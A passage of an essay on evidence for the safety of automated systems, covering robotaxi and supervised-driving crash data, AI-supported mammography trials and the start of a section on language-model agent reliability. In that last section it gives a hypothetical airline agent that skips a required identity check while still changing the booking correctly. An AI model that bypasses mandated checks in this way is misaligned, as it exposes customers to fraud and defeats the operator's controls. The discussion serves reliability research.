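In the supervised car, the owner can catch a confident mistake, but only within a few seconds. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second every second, would start to slow about two seconds after the cones appear. Until then, even an attentive owner has no sign that anything is wrong. The owner can still stop in time by braking hard, at 7 metres per second every second, up to 4.8 seconds after the cones appear. That leaves about 2.8 seconds to notice that the car has not slowed, conclude that it will not, and press the brake. An owner who brakes whenever cones appear has more time, but gets little use out of the system.

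### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs, a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. With each mile as one test, the formula for failure-free testing gives

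n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. The paper concludes that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into public use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until many were on the roads.

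Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. It was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July and was probably near 350 million by mid-November.

However, the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. One person died in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Neither death appears to be the software's fault, but the human rate includes every road death, whoever caused it, so the test has to count deaths in Waymo's miles the same way. If two deaths count, the distance needed rises to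 about 578 million miles.

Crash rates also have to be in the same units to be compared. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo uses this example to explain why it counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. Comparing the number of fatal crashes a fleet was involved in per mile with the national number of deaths per mile would mix two kinds of rate.

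In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes an unchanging system and pattern of use. Waymo's total does not meet that assumption, because it combines many software versions, several cities and a growing range of roads.

The data do not yet support the claim that Waymo's cars kill people less often than human drivers do. CleanTechnica (2025) made this objection when the company had published results for 96 million miles, and Waymo still says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Showing the tenfold improvement that Diess thought insufficient would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or more than eleven further years at the current pace. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started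 the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal the kinds of fatal crashes that only software would cause.

### What the crash records show

Injuries are common enough to measure. The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's own researchers led the work. The company has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles, with these results for crashes in which anyone was hurt:

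| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
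| All injury crashes | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death only | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries and deaths it is about 85% to 99%, which is wide because the estimate is based on three crashes.

The human baseline comes from police records for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. It excludes freeways and does not adjust for time of day. Waymo also raises the baseline to account for the 32% of human injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 74%.

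An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar figure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would typically report to the police. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, so its range of uncertainty from chance alone is about 59% to 75%.

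The IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and decided that this was true of only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. These judgments may explain some differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may account for the gap.

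The IIHS is independent of Waymo, but both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo files under a federal order and mileage that it publishes voluntarily. An omission in the reports or the mileage would therefore affect both results. No other operator publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which cannot show whether any operator's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

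Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports from the IIHS study that driverless vehicles hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers hit driverless vehicles from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones. Other drivers therefore cause most of these crashes in the ordinary sense. Unexpected braking by driverless vehicles could still provoke some of them, but not enough for these vehicles to be hit from behind as often as human-driven ones.

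Streetsblog also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The company does compare its software with a model of such a driver in simulated conflicts.

A group called Impact NYC made a more serious charge, reporting that Waymo cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller (2026) calls the claim wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's count of about three such crashes in 271 million miles. For Waymo's rate to be significantly higher, New York's taxi and for-hire drivers would need to have fewer than one such crash in roughly 440 million miles. Impact NYC may have counted differently, and a comparison based on so few crashes can change completely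 with the definition of a serious injury.

### Failures that came back after a recall

Waymo's cars have a good average record but have repeatedly failed in particular ways. Waymo opened California freeways to its driverless taxis in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. A recall for a software fault usually means a software update. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway driving resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

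On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The next day, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to make it slow down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides for customers everywhere but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

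The ban is reasonable despite the 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure is for surface streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways, where a car may be travelling at high speed when it reaches people working on foot. The cars also share software, so several can make the same mistake on the same day in different cities, whereas human drivers might repeat a mistake at one closure by following one another.

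In one of the May incidents, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in a taxi that drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that there had been signs and flashing lights, and that the car had sped up. The couple were the only people who noticed the error in time, and they could do nothing about it, whereas in a supervised car he could have braked.

Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. Its cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop signs were out. The company finished updating its fleet in November 2025 and recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to examine whether the recall had worked. It did so because most of the incidents had happened after the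 remedy date, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which a pupil was still in the road. The school district then asked Waymo to stay off the streets when children were travelling to and from school.

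Suppose cars wrongly entered a construction zone once in 500,000 freeway miles before such a repair. To show with 95% confidence that the repair has cut the rate tenfold, the company would need 15 million freeway miles without an incursion. Staged closures and simulations could reduce the driving needed if they resemble real roadworks closely enough. The California department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but its published conditions, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, do not specify a failure rate.

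### When stopping or asking for help makes things worse

Driverless cars rely on a safe state, usually a stop at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. Pulling over after a collision is normally right, and the software did so as designed. But it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not establish that. A remote worker could not have realised what had happened before the car moved again.

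Cruise then made the failure worse by the way it dealt with regulators. California suspended its permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and at the end of that year General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

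Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends staff a request for confirmation. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

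Some invented figures show how quickly requests can overwhelm the staff who answer them. A fleet of 1,000 cars sends one request per car per hour, and each takes 30 seconds to answer. That keeps about 8 people busy, so a staff of 20 is more than enough. In a power cut, each moving car sends five requests an hour. Twenty people can answer 2,400 requests an hour, which is enough for only 480 moving cars. At any moment the other 520 are stopped, each waiting about 13 minutes for an answer. The staff perform as well as before, and each car's software is behaving cautiously. The system fails because it treats requests as independent when one event can trigger hundreds.

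Developers can reduce the risk by letting cars handle dark signals without confirmation, by sending one answer to many cars, or by withdrawing cars early in an emergency. Each option has a drawback. Removing the confirmation, for instance, removes a check on the software's decisions when traffic is least predictable.

### Supervising a car that seldom needs it

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, despite having a human supervisor. The sensors' conflicting classifications contributed to the failure, but the National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking built into the car, a Volvo,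 to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The only remaining safeguard was the supervisor, who was watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers could review video of their staff at work but rarely did. The Board named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Prosecutors charged only the supervisor, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had removed an independent guard, delayed the software's response and depended on one person doing a monotonous task that managers rarely checked.

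Owners have less training than test drivers and no manager. The IIHS warns of attention fatigue and misplaced trust in the technology. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot illustrates these risks. In 2022 the agency reported on crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency vehicles or roadside scenes. Where it had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, but Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

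Driver monitoring is supposed to close that gap. The older method measures force on the steering wheel, which shows at most that a hand is on it. NHTSA had alert data for eleven of the crashes it examined in 2022. In nine of them, the driver had received no alert until the last minute before impact, so until then the driver had been meeting the system's requirements. A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes gives better evidence, but a person can face the road and still be thinking about something else. Timing also matters, because an alarm that sounds after five seconds of looking away comes too late for the closed freeway lane, where the driver has 2.8 seconds to act.

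In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 supervised systems, including how well they detected and responded to driver inattention. One was rated acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the alerts were enough. In October 2025 it began another investigation, into reports of Teslas running red lights and breaking other traffic laws with the more advanced Full Self-Driving system switched on.

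Some hazards appear too quickly for a human supervisor to respond. In October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who had walked onto a freeway in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 in the morning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), the driver said that the car had been driving itself. Police said that dashboard camera footage provided by the driver shows the car travelling at about 70 miles per hour, then braking and swerving. In their first account, police did not specify whether the driver or the software braked. At that speed, a car needs about 70 metres to stop even if braking starts immediately, so an alert human driver might also have hit him. In January, a Waymo car hit a child who stepped out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The car had slowed sharply before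 the impact, and the child had minor injuries. A remote worker could not have helped. When hazards appear this quickly, both supervised and driverless cars depend on the software and the speed it chose beforehand.

### The five questions for each design

| | Driverless taxi | Supervised driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Required failure rate | US federal law sets none. Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria in a safety case. | US federal law sets none. NHTSA acts against defects after they appear. |
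| Evidence | Good for injuries on city streets in Waymo's main markets. Too little for deaths, and no published comparison for freeways. | Crash reports without a matching record of miles, so there is no sound public crash rate for owner and software together. |
| What catches errors | Other parts of the software, a safe stop, and remote staff if the software sends a request. | The owner, with emergency braking for some types of collision. |
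| Whether the person can do the job | Usually, for slow problems that the software recognises, as long as few cars need help at once. | For short periods. Nobody can reliably stay alert for hours to take over within three seconds. |
| Whether the organisation learns | Waymo records every crash in detail, but two recalls were followed by the same kind of failure. | Manufacturers can update cars quickly, but NHTSA doubted that Tesla's main remedy had worked. |

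The evidence supports running driverless taxis on the city streets where they have built up a safety record, and limiting their use on new types of road until the operator has evidence for those roads. Supervised assistance is harder to justify as a safety measure, because it relies on the driver to catch the rarest and most urgent errors while making it harder for the driver to stay attentive. Its makers could strengthen the case by publishing crash and mileage data that outsiders can compare with ordinary driving, and by restricting the system to roads where a driver who looks up late still has time to stop.

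## Machine learning in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes examine apparently healthy women by mammogram every year or two. In the screening studies collected in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, only about 6 to 12 women in 1,000 had cancer. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, while many European programmes use two. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 extra readings.

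A missed cancer keeps growing until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it. A false recall brings a healthy woman back for more images and sometimes a biopsy. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating them only harms the patient. This risk, called overdiagnosis, is greatest for some in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue.

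The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the clinic calls back. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. Sensitivity combines the two kinds of cancer:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers wait for interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme, with two readers, found about 70% to 72% of cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study with 39 months of follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity was only 43.7%. Lång and colleagues report that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious when someone reviews the earlier mammogram, so not all of them are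 mistakes.

### The first generation of tools

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) tool for mammography in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

Alberdi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of these tools marked around 90% of cancers. At about two marks per woman, screening 1,000 women of whom 5 have cancer would produce about 2,000 marks, nearly all on healthy tissue.

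Two large US studies found little or no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD). Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared results at 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted CAD. After adopting it, those seven recalled more healthy women and did about 20% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 women (4.15 before and 4.20 after). They found about a third more in situ cancers, though that could have been due to chance, and no more invasive cancers. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600,000 mammograms and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

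The experiments by Alberdi and colleagues suggest a reason, because readers with the tool did much worse than those without it on cancers it had left unmarked. Two of these cancers were missed by all 20 readers who had the tool, but six of the 19 readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other. They also reanalysed an earlier British trial and found that readers who had been unsure about healthy women moved towards the correct decision when they had the tool. The absence of marks apparently reassured readers, which is helpful when a woman is healthy but dangerous when she has cancer.

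### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women aged 40 to 80 came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and all but 172 took part. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or the usual two readers. The women did not know their group, but the 16 radiologists did. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

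The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after their own first look. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which two radiologists read as usual.

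Lång and colleagues' interim analysis, of the first 80,000 women, shows how unevenly the cancers fell across the scores:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two, with marks | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, so they were not simply following the score. Of the 189 women recalled, 136 had cancer.

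### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. The interval cancers took two more years to emerge, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports them.

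| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two readers (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
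| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | 1.09 |

The clearest result is the saving in work. Radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings, which would have taken about 970 hours at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, though nobody measured the time saved.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion. The ecancer article *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. This claim is too strong because the confidence interval also includes no change.

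Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers still undiagnosed in the control group, and it remains unsettled how many of them will appear later and how many will never cause harm. The extra cancers also raise the AI group's sensitivity. With 355 cancers in total and the same 82 or so interval cancers, its sensitivity would be 77% instead of 80.5%.

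The types of cancer found suggest that much of the gain is useful early detection. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, with no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is most likely. The next screening round should show whether the gain is real early detection, which would leave fewer advanced cancers to find. However, the AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. This difference may be due to chance, but it is worth monitoring.

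All the reading took place at one hospital unit, with one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. In that region, the second reader sees the first reader's assessment. A programme whose two readers work independently may catch more cancers without AI, and so gain less from it.

### Routine use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use an AI system called Vara. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, a feature its makers call a safety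 net.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, which may be due to chance. These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, which was needed because some radiologists used the AI software to get through the examinations tagged as normal quickly, then switched to their old software for the rest. Before the adjustment, the AI group had only 8% more cancers found per 1,000 women, and a recall rate 16% higher. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and the result held, but the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of them worked for Vara's manufacturer.

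The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of all cancers in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

The extra cancers detected look less favourable than in Sweden. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were therefore in situ and may carry a risk of overdiagnosis. Results on interval cancers are not yet available.

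### Scans that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations, out of 1,679 in the AI group, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group.

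*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports similar results. The software gave one of its five lowest scores to 58% of the women without cancer and to only 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It also gave those scores to 74 of the study's 305 interval cancers, but radiologists had missed these too. However, the review *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which software could correctly set aside between 17% and 91% of normal mammograms, so a programme would need figures for its own software and threshold.

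These calculations all concern examinations that people did read, and removing the reader would remove the main way to discover a fault. If an update made the software score images from one scanner wrongly, a radiologist would probably notice obvious tumours in low-scoring examinations within weeks. Without a reader, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Spot checks would help little, because at the Swedish rate of one cancer in 5,100 low-scoring examinations, rereading 2,500 of them would find about 0.5 cancers on average. A programme could test its software more efficiently by regularly running it on known cancers from each of its scanners.

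### Why the newer designs did better

CAD gave every reader extra marks to check without reducing the rest of their work. MASAI used the score to shift radiologists' effort towards the women most likely to have cancer. The German safety net interrupted radiologists in fewer than 1% of examinations, after they had made their own judgement.

Such a division of labour would have been impractical with the old tools, which marked the mammograms of well over half of the healthy women in the British trial. A clinic that sent every marked mammogram to a second reader would have saved little work. Better algorithms made the new designs possible, so it is hard to separate the contribution of the algorithms from that of the designs.

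Hernström and colleagues cite some studies that help a little to separate the effects of the algorithm and its marks from those of the division of labour. In Spain, two readers with AI support found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 among similar women screened earlier without it. That gain is close to MASAI's for the same ages, but it involved no triage and saved no work. In two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, AI with a single reader found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers. Better algorithms and marks therefore probably explain much of the extra detection, while the division of labour explains nearly all of the saved reading. No trial has compared the same algorithm in the old and new designs.

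Lång and colleagues also intended MASAI to use automation bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them search harder. They infer from the unchanged rate of false recalls that the bias did no harm. But the harm in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment was missed cancers, so interval cancers are a better test than false recalls. Interval cancers did not clearly increase in MASAI.

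The design still has a weakness that average results can hide. If the software wrongly gives a cancer a score of 3, only one radiologist reads the woman's mammogram, without the software's marks and expecting to find nothing. This single error weakens three safeguards at once, which makes it a common-cause failure. MASAI shows that such cases were too few to outweigh the benefits with the version of the software it tested.

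### Different scanners and new versions

A fixed threshold can have different effects in different places. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received that score. In the British study, researchers first ran Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms, where it detected more cancers than the first reader. They then connected it to 12 working clinics, without letting it affect any decisions, and had to reset the threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones.

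Clinics can notice such a shift quickly if they watch the scores. If 7.2% of examinations usually score 10, a clinic with 1,000 examinations a week expects about 72 such scores, and 100 in one week would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A fall in cancer detection takes much longer to notice. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year might expect 320 cancers, give or take 35, so a 10% fall could be mistaken for chance variation even after a whole year. Watching the scores shows that something has changed, but not whether the software is missing cancers.

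Updates raise the same difficulty. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial system, apparently the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% and 45.0%). The update brought the software's results closer to the radiologists' but did not make it better at finding the cancers they miss, which is where a second check is most useful.

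The German software was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models, so the results are an average over several versions. The MASAI researchers plan to keep their mammograms and run new versions on them. That would reveal a version that scores known cancers badly. However, much of the earlier evidence no longer applies once a model is retrained, and testing on stored images does not reveal how radiologists will react to the new scores.

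### What regulators require after approval

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer states which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

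The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on their devices in use, report serious incidents and submit significant changes to the body that certified the device. Great Britain strengthened similar duties in June 2025. The German manufacturer monitored its software's predictions live to comply with such rules.

The European rules require manufacturers to choose indicators and thresholds for this monitoring, but do not specify how large a fall in sensitivity should stop the use of a device. Manufacturers can see the scores, but they seldom have the most important data, which are the cancer registry and hospital records of women diagnosed with cancer after a clear result. Useful monitoring therefore depends on screening programmes linking each interval cancer to the software version and score used in the original decision.

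### The five questions for breast screening

1. No regulator sets a required failure rate for the combination of radiologist and software. MASAI's researchers set their own limit of 20% more interval cancers. At the rate in their control group that would be about 350 additional interval cancers per million women screened, and whether the saved work justifies such a risk is a decision for the public as well as for radiologists.
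2. The evidence is unusually good, because a randomised trial measured the people and the software together and waited for the missed cancers to appear. It covers one version of one system at one Swedish unit. Other programmes have reason to adopt the same design, provided they measure their own results, but they have much weaker grounds for leaving scans unread.
3. The radiologist can catch a cancer that the software scores too low, and the software's marks can draw attention to one that the radiologist has overlooked. A second radiologist checks only the highest scores. Cancers that get past all of them come to light through symptoms or at the next screening.
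4. Radiologists can do the job well for high scores, where they meet a cancer every 14 examinations. With the lowest scores they would read for about 100 hours, at 50 examinations an hour, to find one. A programme should therefore seed this work with known cancers to measure how many its radiologists notice.
5. Screening programmes with a cancer registry can learn from their misses, which few other users of machine learning can do. The lesson arrives up to two years late, however, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software.

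## Language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a company database. An airline might use one to change customers' bookings, or a software company to write code. Breast-screening software answers the same question about every image, and interval cancers eventually reveal many of its wrong answers. By contrast, an agent gets a different task each time, and often nobody finds out later whether it did the right thing.

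In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent, what conditions it will operate in, or how often it will face each kind of demand. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so testers cannot test it on a representative sample of its work.

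Failure is hard to define because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Suppose an airline requires its agent to verify every caller's identity, but the agent skips the check when a caller gives a booking number, then changes the booking correctly. The caller was the real customer, so nobody was harmed, but a stranger who guessed the number could have changed the booking too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use a stricter standard that counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and counts it as a success when an agent detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. This standard is difficult to enforce because, as they note, the reasoning a model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer.

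Agents take actions as well as answer questions, and some actions are irreversible. A person can correct a wrong answer before using it, but may be unable to recover a deleted file or a payment. Stopping partway through a task can also do harm. An agent that halts after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer with no flight.

### Twelve measurements of an agent's behaviour

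Rabanser and colleagues did not try to estimate a probability of failure. They measured twelve aspects of behaviour in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
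| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and time are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
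| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 verified tasks from the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes a database. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

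Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2 per call. After each task, they prompted the agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the records for broken rules.

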